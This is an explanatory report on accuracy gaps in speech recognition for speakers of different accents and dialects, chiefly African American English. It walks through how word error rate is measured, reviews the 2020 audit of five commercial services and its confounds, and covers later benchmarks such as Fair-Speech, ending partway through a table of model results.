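# Fairness gaps in speech technology across accents and dialects: documented cases and proposed remedies

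## How speech recognition works and how accuracy gaps are measured

Speech recognition converts recorded or live speech into text. Phones and smart speakers use it to take commands, doctors use it to dictate notes, and some employers and testing companies use it to process recorded interviews and spoken exams before scoring them. It works better for some speakers than for others. Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2020 that five commercial services made roughly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers in the United States. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 400 studies of bias and fairness across speech technology. Much of the inequality follows accent and dialect. Judging its size requires some knowledge of linguistics and of how the systems work, as well as a close look at how errors are scored, because the scoring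 has problems of its own.

### Accent, dialect and the standard variety

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language that reflects the speaker's region, social group or first language. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary. Someone from Glasgow who reads a newspaper article aloud keeps a Glasgow accent but uses the journalist's grammar, so a recording can test a speech recognition system on the accent but hardly on the dialect. The standard variety is the one that schools, broadcasters and employers treat as the norm because of its social status, not its linguistic merit. People who speak it also have an accent, but Lin and colleagues point out that speech technology tends to treat them as unaccented and everyone else as a deviation.

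Much of the research on English concerns African American English (AAE), a variety that many Black Americans speak. *Social Dialects*, a statement by the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, notes that most AAE speakers are Black but that not all Black people speak it. Linguists publicly defended its legitimacy in the winter of 1996–97, after the school board of Oakland, California, announced that teachers would take account of AAE and newspapers around the world mocked the idea. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) called AAE "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". It added that the distinction between languages and dialects is mostly social and political, noting that speakers of different Chinese "dialects" cannot understand each other, while speakers of Swedish and Norwegian, officially two languages,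 generally can.

Speakers of African American English (AAE) follow grammatical rules when they leave out "is" or "are", as in "he a pastor", though this sounds to outsiders like a dropped word. In *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum explains that the verb must be in the present tense, in the second or third person, unstressed and affirmative, and cannot open the clause. Speakers therefore keep it in "I was cool", in "I'm all right", and at the end of "couldn't nobody say what color he is", where it is stressed. A bare "be" marks habitual action, so "he be singin'" means that he usually sings, not that he is singing now. Arabic, Hungarian and Russian also leave out the verb "to be" under similar conditions. Carelessness would not produce such a regular pattern, and a machine can learn it if its training data contain enough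 examples.

### From sound to text

Speech recognisers differ in their later steps, but most begin by cutting the sound into short overlapping slices and measuring how much energy each slice has at different frequencies. OpenAI's Whisper, introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), takes a 25-millisecond slice every 10 milliseconds and measures 80 frequency bands in each.

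For decades a recogniser consisted of separate parts. An acoustic model mapped slices of audio to speech sounds, a pronunciation dictionary mapped strings of sounds to words, and a language model estimated which words were likely to follow which. The program then searched for the sentence with the best combined score. Many speakers in the American South, for example, pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike, so the acoustic model could not separate the two, but the language model would rate "pen" as more likely after "paper and". *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) explains that engineers trained each part separately and that people maintained the dictionary by hand. An accent could cause errors in the acoustic model, or in the dictionary if it lacked the speaker's pronunciation. Neural networks first replaced the statistical methods inside the acoustic model and later the whole system. In *End-to-End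 Speech Recognition*, Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) credit deep learning with cutting word error rates by more than half within a decade.

One way to build the whole chain as a single network leaves out the language model. For every slice of audio, the network outputs a character or a blank, and a fixed rule merges repeats and deletes blanks, so that "CC-A-TT" becomes "CAT". Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* that the network learns no language model because its prediction for one character does not depend on the characters it has already produced. The best-known model that researchers use in this way is wav2vec 2.0. It first learns from untranscribed audio by identifying masked stretches of sound, and then needs little transcribed speech. As little as ten minutes gave strong results on a benchmark of read audiobooks. Such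 a model spells words roughly as they sound, which makes it a useful comparison for studying what a language model adds.

Whisper belongs to the second generation, the encoder-decoder models. An encoder turns the audio into numbers and a decoder turns the numbers into text, one piece at a time. At each step the decoder estimates

$$P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, X),$$

the probability of the next piece of text $y_i$ given the audio $X$ and everything it has written so far. Nobody hands the decoder a language model, but it picks one up from its training transcripts, which in Whisper's case came with 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Radford and colleagues call it an "audio-conditional language model". During development it tended to write down plausible names for the speakers, almost always wrong, because many web transcripts name the speaker and the audio rarely reveals who is talking.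 The team removed the habit with a short round of fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The episode is a mild case of a general trait. Where the sound leaves room for doubt, such a model writes what its transcripts make likely, and sometimes it produces a hallucination, text that nobody said. For an AAE speaker the likely text may be the Standard English version of the sentence.

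The newest speech recognition systems use a decoder that has already been trained on a large amount of text. The *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that covers Mandarin, English and 13 Chinese dialect groups. An encoder processes the audio, an adapter converts the result into a form that a large language model accepts, and the language model, Tencent's Hy3, writes the transcript. Users can supply a list of names or a summary of the conversation as a hint. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that a language model trained heavily on standard written English might alter speech in other varieties to match it. The language model could also improve accuracy for those varieties by using context to identify words with unfamiliar pronunciations.

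The source of the training transcripts has also changed. Radford and colleagues filtered out text that looked machine-made so that Whisper would not learn "transcript-ese". The Hy ASR team used several existing recognisers to transcribe tens of millions of hours of web audio and combined the results by voting. If those recognisers share a tendency, such as standardising what speakers say, a model trained on their transcripts would presumably learn it too.

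### Word error rate

The usual score is the word error rate (WER). A person first writes a reference transcript. A program then lines up the machine's output with it and counts the fewest changes that separate the two:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference. Suppose a patient says "she told me the clinic opens at nine" and the machine transcribes it as "she told me clinic open at nine thirty". The machine has deleted "the", substituted "open" for "opens" and inserted "thirty". Three errors over eight reference words give a WER of 37.5%. For languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese, researchers count characters instead and report a character error rate.

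Two of the errors in that example are harmless and the third could make somebody late for an appointment, but all three count equally. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) makes this objection and adds that in tonal languages, a transcript can look nearly right but lose the tones that distinguish meanings.

WER can also exceed 100%, because a system can insert any number of words while $N$ stays fixed. If someone says "yes please" and the transcript reads "yes please thank you for watching", four insertions over two spoken words give a WER of 200%. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) found individual speakers whose average WER exceeded 100% in a corpus of voice commands, and they removed extreme outliers before comparing groups. Removing outliers keeps one odd recording from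 dominating a group's average, but it could also exclude the people whom a system serves worst.

Researchers must also choose how to average errors. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a benchmark of African speech that switches between languages, divides all errors by all reference words. Herron and colleagues instead want researchers to compute a rate for each speaker first, then average those rates. If one person speaks 900 words at a WER of 10% and another speaks 100 words at 50%, pooling the words gives 14%, while averaging the speakers gives 30%. Both figures are correct, but the speaker average seems better for judging how a service treats people, because it doesn't give more weight to those who talk more.

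### When the reference is the problem

Calculating word error rate (WER) means treating the reference transcript as correct. If a speaker says "he a pastor" and the reference records it exactly, a machine that writes "he's a pastor" gets one word in three wrong, a WER of 33%, although the meaning is intact. If the transcriber has changed the reference to "he's a pastor", the same output scores 0%, and an exact transcription of the speaker's words scores 33%. Standardising a dialect can therefore raise or lower a system's WER, depending on whether the transcriber also standardised the reference.

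In *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024) measured how much transcription choices vary by comparing six transcripts of about ten hours of interviews from CORAAL, a public collection of African American English (AAE) speech. Linguists had made one transcript for the collection, professional transcribers made three, and speech recognition systems made two. When one human transcript was scored against another, the word error rate was between 10% and 20%. The systems' error rates rose or fell by 5%, apparently in percentage points, when a different human transcript served as the reference. Of the three sources of difference tested, the largest was verbatim style, meaning whether the transcriber kept "um", false starts and repeated words. Grammar that separates AAE from Standard English came second, and contractions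 and spellings such as "gonna" explained little.

A likely cause is the instructions that transcribers receive. The company Rev.com told its transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". Someone who regards "he a pastor" as a mistake will interpret that instruction differently from someone who knows AAE. (Five of the seven authors worked at Rev.com, so they are partly criticising their own firm.) Rev trained its recogniser on the work of the same pool of transcribers, and the recogniser's output resembled theirs.

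The verbatim problem also affects mainstream benchmarks. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) compared verbatim and cleaned-up transcripts of the same recordings, keeping the content words identical. The two versions differed by 3.7% WER on TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks, and by 12.1% on AMI, a collection of meetings. Whisper's WER on the talks was 5.7% against one version and 7.3% against the other, while the share of content words it lost stayed at 3.8%.

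Accuracy is harder to measure for dialects without a standard spelling. Swiss German evaluations pair dialect speech with Standard German text, so the system must translate as well as recognise speech, and a valid translation counts as an error if its wording differs from the reference. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports a raw WER of 25.6%, which falls to 13.8% after excluding differences of convention.

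Researchers can fix some of this by normalising the text before scoring, using a program to unify spellings, contractions and punctuation in both the reference and the output. Radford and colleagues saw WER fall by up to half on several datasets, but warned that their rules might favour Whisper because they had developed them by inspecting its output. Normalising can also hide real errors. *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026) describes normalisers that delete vowel signs and so produce misleadingly low error rates. Similarly, a rule that treated "he" and "he's" as equal would remove false errors but also hide cases where a system erases AAE grammar. Researchers can instead score against several valid references, as they have done for dialectal Arabic, but this takes more work because someone has to write the extra references.

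These effects may not cancel out when researchers compare groups. Tidied reference transcripts may match one group's speech but misrepresent another's, which widens the measured gap. If the system standardises speech in the same way as the transcriber, the measured gap is smaller than the real one. A difference of two or three percentage points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who wrote the references and what rules they followed, but transcription choices are much less likely to explain a difference of twenty.

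### From error rates to gaps

An accuracy gap is the difference in word error rate (WER) between groups of speakers. Suppose a system has a WER of 10% for speakers of the standard variety and 20% for speakers of a dialect. The absolute gap is 10 percentage points. The relative gap is that difference divided by the lower rate, or 100%. The worst-to-best ratio is the higher rate divided by the lower, or 2; a ratio of 1 would mean equal accuracy. Herron and colleagues describe studies that compare each group with the average of the whole dataset instead of the best-served group, so a relative gap is hard to interpret unless its baseline is stated.

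The measures can disagree. In this invented example a company replaces its old system with a better one:

| | WER, standard variety | WER, dialect | Gap in points | Relative gap | Worst-to-best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 10% | 20% | 10 | 100% | 2 |
| New system | 3% | 9% | 6 | 200% | 3 |

Errors fall for both groups and the gap in percentage points narrows, but the ratio of their error rates rises from 2 to 3 because errors fall by 70% for speakers of the standard variety and by only 55% for speakers of the dialect. Ginjala and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model. Someone who wants readable captions should prefer the new system regardless of the ratio. The ratio indicates whether progress is going mainly to people the technology already served well.

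A low ratio between groups' error rates can hide poor accuracy for all of them. Error rates of 40% and 44% give a ratio of only 1.1, but the transcripts are unusable, which Ginjala and colleagues call "low-accuracy parity". Any summary of the gap therefore has to include the error rate for each group. When there are more than two groups, the ratio also reflects only the highest and lowest rates. Lin and colleagues list alternatives, such as the average distance of all groups from the mean. Developers' claims of improvement need similar care because relative and absolute reductions can give different impressions. On a test set of Mandarin and its subdialects, the *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* gives an error rate of 3.77%, compared with 5.17% for a preview version, a reduction of 27.1% in relative terms and 1.4 percentage points in absolute terms.

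None of these formulas shows why a gap exists. Herron and colleagues point out that groups in a dataset may differ in background noise or in the difficulty of what they say. Having everyone say the same words removes the difference in difficulty, but it also removes any dialect grammar and vocabulary the speakers would have used on their own.

The harm caused by an accuracy gap depends on how people use the transcript. The same ten-point gap may make one person repeat a question about the weather and put the wrong drug dose in another person's medical record. Some of the harm doesn't appear in a transcript. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders to the technology.

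## Audits of commercial transcription services on recorded interviews

Outsiders can audit a company's speech recognition service by sending it recordings and scoring the transcripts. They don't need the company's help or access to its model. The best-known audit, from 2020, tested five services on interviews with Black and white Americans. A few smaller audits came before it.

### Early tests of captions and smart speakers

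*Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017), one of the first audits, used "accent tag" videos, in which people say where they come from and read out words whose pronunciation varies by region, such as "caramel", "lawyer" and "syrup". Tatman checked the captions of 80 speakers by hand, with eight men and eight women each from California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. The captions had a reliably higher word error rate (WER) for Scots than for Americans or New Zealanders, and for women than for men. Isolated words are harder to caption than ordinary speech because they give a language model no context, but this applied to all the speakers. However, the speakers used their own microphones, and with 16 people per region, a few poor microphones could shift an average.

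To check whether pitch explained the gender difference, Tatman recorded one woman reading the list, shifted the recording up and down by as much as 60 hertz and uploaded all seven versions. Pitch made no significant difference, but the captions contained only nine errors in 434 words, so the test had little chance of detecting an effect. In *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, Tatman and Kasten (2017) compared four American dialects on YouTube and Microsoft's Bing Speech and found no gender gap. YouTube's error rates differed reliably by dialect and by race, and were lowest for speakers of General American and for white speakers. Bing's differences were not statistically reliable.

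In July 2018 the Washington Post, in an article that NDTV reprinted, reported a test of smart speakers by the Vancouver firm Globalme. The firm had people across the United States and Canada say 70 set commands to Amazon and Google devices, then judged the replies. Google Home was 3% less likely to respond accurately to Southern accents than to Western ones. The devices understood people whose first language was Spanish 6% less often than people who grew up around California or Washington. The devices did worst on commands to play media. Engadget's *Voice assistants still have problems understanding strong accents* (2018) reports 79.9% accuracy on these commands for Spanish accents, about 12 points below the comparison group.

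The article reported that in the second test, Alexa's transcripts contained about 30% more inaccuracies for people with non-native accents. Silge (2018), who analysed the data for the testing firm Pulse Labs, explained in *Amazon Alexa and Accented English* that this figure rested on little evidence. The firm had 99 recordings of people reading news headlines, and only 20 came from non-native speakers. Transcripts for non-native speakers needed an average of 12.0 single-character corrections, compared with 8.7 for people with "flat" American accents. If accent made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 18% of the time. Silge estimated that a reliable answer would take about 90 recordings per group. The data showed no clear difference for Southern, British and Australian accents.

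### The 2020 audit of five services

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on conversational speech from recorded interviews. The recordings of Black speakers came from CORAAL, a public collection of interviews with speakers of African American English (AAE). Linguists keep adding to CORAAL, which now holds more than 220 interviews with people born between 1888 and 2005, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026). The 2020 audit used interviews from Princeville, a rural and almost entirely Black community in North Carolina, from Washington, DC, and from Rochester, New York. The recordings of white speakers came from a similar project, Voices of California, which had interviewed people in Sacramento and in rural Humboldt County.

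Interviews can misrepresent everyday speech because people may shift toward standard forms when the interviewer is a stranger or is not African American. For this reason, the 2026 paper uses only 48 CORAAL interviews, all conducted by African American interviewers who knew the speaker well. If some speakers in the 2020 audit shifted in this way, they used less AAE in their recordings than they do at home, and the audit would understate the errors they usually face.

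Koenecke and colleagues cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke, leaving out interviews with a lot of background noise. They then matched snippets from Black and white speakers by age, gender and length, because age and gender also affect accuracy. This left 2,141 snippets per group, 19.8 hours in all, from 73 Black and 42 white speakers. Before scoring, they standardized spellings in the human and machine transcripts, such as changing "gonna" to "going to", and deleted filler words and expletives. They also changed "aks" to "ask" in the human transcripts, since no service writes the AAE pronunciation. These steps remove much of the variation in transcription style that can distort a WER.

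A service that standardised the grammar of African American English (AAE) would still incur errors, but the effect is probably small. A linguist examined a sample of snippets, which averaged 47 words and half an AAE grammatical feature each, or about one feature per hundred words. Standardising every feature would by itself add roughly one percentage point to the error rate.

Averaged over the five services, the word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, a gap of 16 points. Microsoft's service had the lowest rates, 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, 45% and 23%. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that Apple's made more errors because it transcribed speech as it arrived, while the others appeared to process a whole snippet first. Stanford News (2020) described the averages as the percentage of words that the systems "misunderstood", which is a little too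 strong because WER also counts inserted words and harmless slips.

Black men had the highest word error rate, 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. The gap also looks larger when measured by how often transcripts failed badly. Averaged over the services, 23% of snippets from Black speakers had a word error rate above 50%, compared with 1.6% from white speakers.

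### Dialect density

Error rates for Black speakers varied widely by location, so race alone does not explain the results. The median snippet had a word error rate of 38% in Princeville and 31% in Washington, but only 20% in Rochester, close to the medians for white speakers in Sacramento (18%) and Humboldt (15%).

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that people in Rochester used fewer features of AAE. To check, a linguist familiar with the variety listened to 50 snippets from each of the three places and calculated each snippet's dialect density measure, which is the number of AAE features divided by the number of words.

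The paper illustrates dialect density with a sentence from Princeville: "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." The speaker drops the final consonant of "at", begins "that" with something like a "d", and turns the first "r" of "enterprise" into a vowel. The sentence also has two grammatical features of the dialect, the missing plural "-s" on "name" and the use of "done" to mark the change as completed. Five features in 13 words give a density of 5/13, or 0.38.

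Average dialect density was 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester, the same ranking as the error rates. It was higher for men (0.13) than for women (0.096), which fits the higher error rate for Black men. Across the 150 snippets, word error rate tended to rise with density. Two other linguists each rescored ten snippets, and their scores correlated with the first linguist's at 0.92 and 0.74, so the counting seems reasonably consistent. However, the measure gives every feature equal weight, and there is no reason to expect a dropped consonant and a completive "done" to be equally hard for a machine to transcribe.

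### Sounds, words or grammar

Koenecke and colleagues next tried to find out which part of the systems failed. Commercial speech recognisers at the time generally had an acoustic model and a language model. The researchers could inspect neither, so they looked for indirect evidence.

The team first tested whether unfamiliar words caused the extra errors, since a service cannot transcribe a word outside its vocabulary. They approximated each service's vocabulary by collecting every word that appeared in its transcripts. Google's list had 8,852 words, which covered 98.7% of what the Black speakers said and 98.6% of what the white speakers said. The other services gave similar results, so missing words cannot account for a gap of 16 points.

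A language model might know all the words and still find the sentences unlikely. The standard measure of this is perplexity. For a text of $N$ words $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a model that assigns probabilities $P$, Koenecke and colleagues define it as

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

If a model gave each word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, and a lower figure means the text is easier to predict. Since the services' own language models were secret, the team used three public ones. Perplexity was lower for the Black speakers' words in all three. GPT-2, an early text model from OpenAI, had an average perplexity of 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers.

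The same model did badly on AAE phrases that leave out a form of "be". "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor", and "where they from" had a perplexity of 570, compared with 20 for the standard version. But the omission made almost no difference in "we able to fight for the cause" (54 and 51).

The language model could penalise Black speakers' grammar and still have a lower average perplexity for them. According to Koenecke and colleagues, one reason is that the Black speakers used fewer different words (5,651, compared with 6,280), and a smaller vocabulary is easier to predict. The rarity of the grammatical features must also matter, because at about one per hundred words, even a large penalty has little effect on the average. The perplexity test therefore gives good reason to doubt that grammar caused most of the errors, but it doesn't show that language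 models handle AAE grammar well. *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Martin and Tang, 2020) examines that narrower question for the habitual "be", using more than 100 hours of AAE speech.

The last test came closest to isolating pronunciation. Koenecke and colleagues found 206 cases in which a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had said an identical phrase of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the". The table gives the error rates they reported for these phrases, along with the gaps and ratios calculated from those rates.

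| Service | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% | 16 | 2.3 |
| IBM | 21% | 10% | 11 | 2.1 |
| Google | 17% | 11% | 6 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 10 | 2.3 |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 6 | 1.9 |

Koenecke and colleagues write that error rates were about twice as high for Black speakers on every service, though Google's was only about 55% higher for them. They also call the gap on identical phrases "equally large", which is true of the ratio but not of the difference in percentage points. Averaged over the services, the ratio is 2.0 on the identical phrases and 1.8 on the full set, while the gap is about 10 points on the phrases and 16 on the full set. The six-point difference between those gaps cannot be attributed to grammar or vocabulary, because the identical phrases were short and common, which reduced errors for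 everyone.

Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the gap came mainly from the acoustic models, and that the companies had probably trained them on too little speech from Black people. The first conclusion seems well supported if the recordings themselves were comparable. Comparing identical phrases controls for what people said, but the phrases come from the same interviews, so they would also show a gap if one group's recordings were harder to transcribe for some other reason.

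### Region and recording equipment

In the study by Koenecke and colleagues, all the white speakers were in California and all the Black speakers were in the East, so some of the gap in error rates between the two groups might reflect regional accents. The researchers acknowledged this but replied that error rates rose with dialect density, and that the two California sites had similar error rates although one is a state capital and the other is rural.

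The second reply is weak, because two places in one state are little evidence of how California differs from the East Coast. Rochester is better evidence. It is an eastern city, but the services transcribed its Black speakers, who used few AAE features, almost as well as white Californians. If eastern speech in general were the problem, the services should have transcribed the Rochester speakers badly too. Koenecke and colleagues still asked for a comparison of Black and white speakers from the same region. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) has since made that comparison with four services in the Pacific Northwest.

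The other worry is that the recording equipment varied. Interviewers recorded the Princeville speakers on cassette in 2004 and everyone else on digital devices between 2014 and 2017. Koenecke and colleagues disclosed this and thought it unlikely to affect their main results. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov were less sure, and in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (2024) they proposed that the CORAAL interviews are subject to "confounding by provenance", meaning that both the dialect and the quality of the recording depend on where an interview took place. If the people who use the most AAE features also have the worst recordings, errors caused by bad audio can be mistaken for an effect of dialect.

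Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper on a later, larger release of the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL). On full interviews, Whisper's word error rate was 33% for the Princeville tapes and 14% for Rochester. The second-worst result, 27%, was for the Lower East Side of Manhattan, where the interviewers used a digital recorder but did not give the interviewee a separate microphone. Error rates were higher when Li and colleagues cut the interviews into single utterances, with Princeville's reaching 56%, about twice the rate for two sites in Georgia.

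Li and colleagues also tested Whisper on *This Side of the River*, a documentary about Princeville in which residents answer questions much as they do in the CORAAL interviews, but are recorded with professional equipment. Whisper's word error rate on 316 utterances by Black residents was 29%, roughly half its rate on the CORAAL tapes.

This comparison makes it likely that audio quality has an effect, but the recordings differ in more than equipment. The film features different people, who may speak more formally to a camera, and filmmakers tend to keep clips that are easy to follow. Li and colleagues acknowledge that speaking style needs further study. The film is also on YouTube, so Whisper might have been trained on it.

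Their own data suggest that recording on tape doesn't always reduce accuracy so much. CORAAL has two sets of interviews from Washington, one recorded on tape and one recorded digitally. On full interviews, Whisper's WER was 22% for the taped set and 20% for the digital set, although the taped set did considerably worse when cut into utterances.

Li and colleagues also found evidence that Princeville's language is distinctive. They trained small language models on the transcripts from each site and measured how well these predicted the transcripts from the others. The comparison uses only text, so tape noise cannot affect it directly. Princeville was the hardest to predict, with perplexities between 9 and 14, while most of the other results were between 7 and 9. These figures are much lower than GPT-2's because the models predict single characters. Princeville therefore combines the most unusual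 language with some of the worst audio, and the CORAAL recordings alone can't separate the two effects.

The use of cassettes in Princeville weakens the argument from dialect density more than it weakens the main finding. Princeville had the highest density, the highest error rate and the only cassettes in the 2020 audit. The trend line that Koenecke and colleagues published pools all three sites, so part of its slope may come from the tapes. A trend within a single site would be more convincing, because the equipment would be the same for everyone. Washington had nearly twice Rochester's density and a median WER 11 points higher, and cassettes can't explain that difference because interviewers recorded both sites digitally in 2016.

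The racial gap also remains without Princeville. Weighting each site's median by its number of speakers gives a WER of about 31% for the three groups of Black speakers and 16% for the white speakers. Leaving out Princeville lowers the first figure to about 28%. This calculation is rough because the audit averages over snippets, not speakers, but it suggests the cassettes explain only a small part of the gap. Li and colleagues tested no white speakers, so their results can't show how large the gap would be with equally good audio.

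The audit had about 29 snippets per Black speaker and 51 per white speaker. Snippets from one person tend to resemble each other, so 2,141 snippets carry less information than they would if each came from a different person. *Model based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, which takes the 2020 audit as its starting point, proposes a regression that accounts for differences between individual speakers. A gap of 16 points would probably remain after this adjustment. The figure for Rochester is much less reliable because it rests on 13 people, and Koenecke and colleagues warn that the differences between places might be peculiar to their sample.

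Li and colleagues also question whether a high WER makes a transcript useless. They used a language model to score how close in meaning each Whisper transcript was to the human one. Of 766 utterances with a WER above 80%, about a third had at least moderate similarity, including 53 with high similarity. A transcript can score well despite a wrong name or a missing "not", so this is weak evidence that a reader could rely on those transcripts. It does mean that the 23% of snippets with a WER above 50% in the 2020 audit probably include some that a reader could follow.

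### Newer systems

The 2020 scores are out of date because the companies have replaced or updated their systems since the journal received the paper in October 2019. HKS Spotlight reports that the audit helped inspire a recorded poem by the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and that the team continued to advise organisations on how to adjust their systems.

In 2021 the British company Speechmatics tested its new software on the data from the 2020 study and reported an accuracy of 82.8% for Black speakers, compared with 68.6% for both Google and Amazon. NBC DFW's *A Start-Up Says Its Voice Recognition Tech Beats Google and Amazon* attributes the rivals' scores to Stanford, so Speechmatics seems to have compared its latest system with older versions of the others, which would make the ranking unfair. If accuracy here means 100% minus WER, Speechmatics had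 an error rate of about 17% for Black speakers, slightly below the 19% that the five services in the 2020 study averaged for white speakers. The figure covers only Black speakers, so it shows progress but not whether the gap narrowed.

Nobody appears to have published a re-run of the full matched set of Black and white speakers on systems from 2025 or 2026. The closest is a benchmark in Centific's *PRISM evaluation suite* (2026), which tests how different prompts and example transcripts affect the WER of four frontier models on 200 utterances from CORAAL. Since CORAAL contains only AAE speakers, a low WER would show that the models transcribe AAE well, but not how large the gap between Black and white speakers is. The sample prompt also tells the model about the speaker's background, which an ordinary transcription service would not usually know. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava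 and colleagues found that gaps on other collections of accented English did not reliably shrink across 16 systems released from 2021 to 2025.

Even a full re-run would leave the causes uncertain, because outsiders can see only a closed service's inputs and outputs. Koenecke and colleagues could reconstruct part of each vocabulary and substitute public language models for the companies' own, but they could not check their explanation that the companies had trained their systems on too little speech from Black people. Tatman made the same guess about YouTube and could not check it either. The method Koenecke and colleagues used would also be harder to apply today, because many newer systems have no separate acoustic and language models to compare.

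CORAAL is public, so a company may have trained its system on the same interviews that an auditor later uses to test it. A low WER on those interviews might then be a poor guide to how well the system transcribes other AAE speakers. New recordings avoid this problem as long as they stay out of training data. Akomoize, Aryal and Washington (2026), at Howard University, have collected and transcribed more than 200 hours of AAE speakers answering questions, and are using some of the recordings to test Whisper, Amazon Transcribe and Deepgram.

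## Tests on scripted speech from known groups of speakers

When interviews are recorded in different towns on different equipment, it is hard to tell how much of an accuracy gap comes from the speakers themselves. Researchers can reduce this doubt by collecting recordings for the purpose, noting each speaker's age, gender, ethnicity or accent and having them read sentences or answer set prompts. If two groups say similar things into similar devices, a difference in word error rate (WER) is more likely to reflect how they speak. However, scripted speech is less realistic because it contains little dialect grammar.

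### Fair-Speech and Common Voice

*Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes Fair-Speech, a dataset Meta built to compare groups of speakers. In the United States, 593 paid participants used mobile devices to record about 26,500 voice-assistant commands for tasks such as playing music, calling and dictation. The participants reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language. They included 180 Black, 124 white, 105 Native American, 82 Asian and 63 Hispanic speakers, but only 22 Pacific Islanders and 17 people of Middle Eastern or North African origin.

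For Fair-Speech, Veliche and colleagues gave everyone the same broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, but let people choose their own words because reading aloud sounds unnatural. Meta's page for the dataset calls the commands "unscripted". Ginjala and colleagues mistakenly write that everyone read the same sentences, and conclude that vocabulary cannot explain any differences. Herron and colleagues counted the words missing from a standard English dictionary and found little variation between the larger groups. This is some evidence that vocabulary differed little between those groups, but it does not address grammar. Presumably only some Black participants used the grammar of African American English (AAE), and none of the studies below measures how much AAE each person spoke.

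Common Voice is a volunteer project that Mozilla started in 2017. *Common Voice* (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, 2019) describes how people read sentences from a screen and other volunteers vote on whether each recording matches its text. Many sentences come from Wikipedia. The test set leaves out repeated sentences, so speakers with different accents read different texts, and who gets the difficult names is a matter of chance. Reporting an accent is optional. Of roughly 16,400 English test recordings in a recent release, only 2,333 belong to the six accent groups that Ginjala and colleagues compared, and the smallest group, African accents, has 51. *Artie Bias Corpus* (Meyer, 2020) introduced an early test set drawn from the project, on which Mozilla's DeepSpeech transcribed American English more accurately than Indian English.

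Meta's first results on Fair-Speech showed a large racial gap. Whisper-large-v2 had a word error rate of 9.5% for Black speakers, 4.0% for white speakers and 3.7% for Asian speakers. A model that Meta trained on about 30,000 hours of transcribed video had rates of 14.2% for Black speakers and 6.3% for white speakers. A model nearly six times as large, trained on over two million hours of mostly machine-transcribed video, had lower rates of 4.9% and 4.0%.

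Veliche and colleagues also analysed the larger model's errors with the regression from *Model based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, which allows for differences between individual speakers. By that estimate, the error rate for Black speakers was still about twice the rate for white speakers, although the gap between the pooled averages had almost closed. A few white speakers with very high error rates could explain the mismatch, because they would raise the pooled average for white speakers a lot but have much less effect on the regression's estimate for a typical white speaker.

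### Nine models, three generations

In April 2026 Ginjala and colleagues published the widest comparison on these two datasets. They tested nine models that anyone can download. Wav2vec 2.0 has no language model, and three sizes of Whisper learned one from their training transcripts. The other five pass the audio to a large language model already trained on text: two sizes of Qwen3-ASR, Canary-Qwen and two sizes of Granite-Speech. The table gives the models' error rates on Fair-Speech and the Black-to-white ratios calculated from them.

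| Model | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Best-served group | Black-to-white ratio | Worst-to-best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 41.6% | 26.3% | White, 26.3% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | 18.6% | 10.5% | Asian, 4.6% | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Whisper-medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | Asian, 3.8% | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | Asian, 3.3% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
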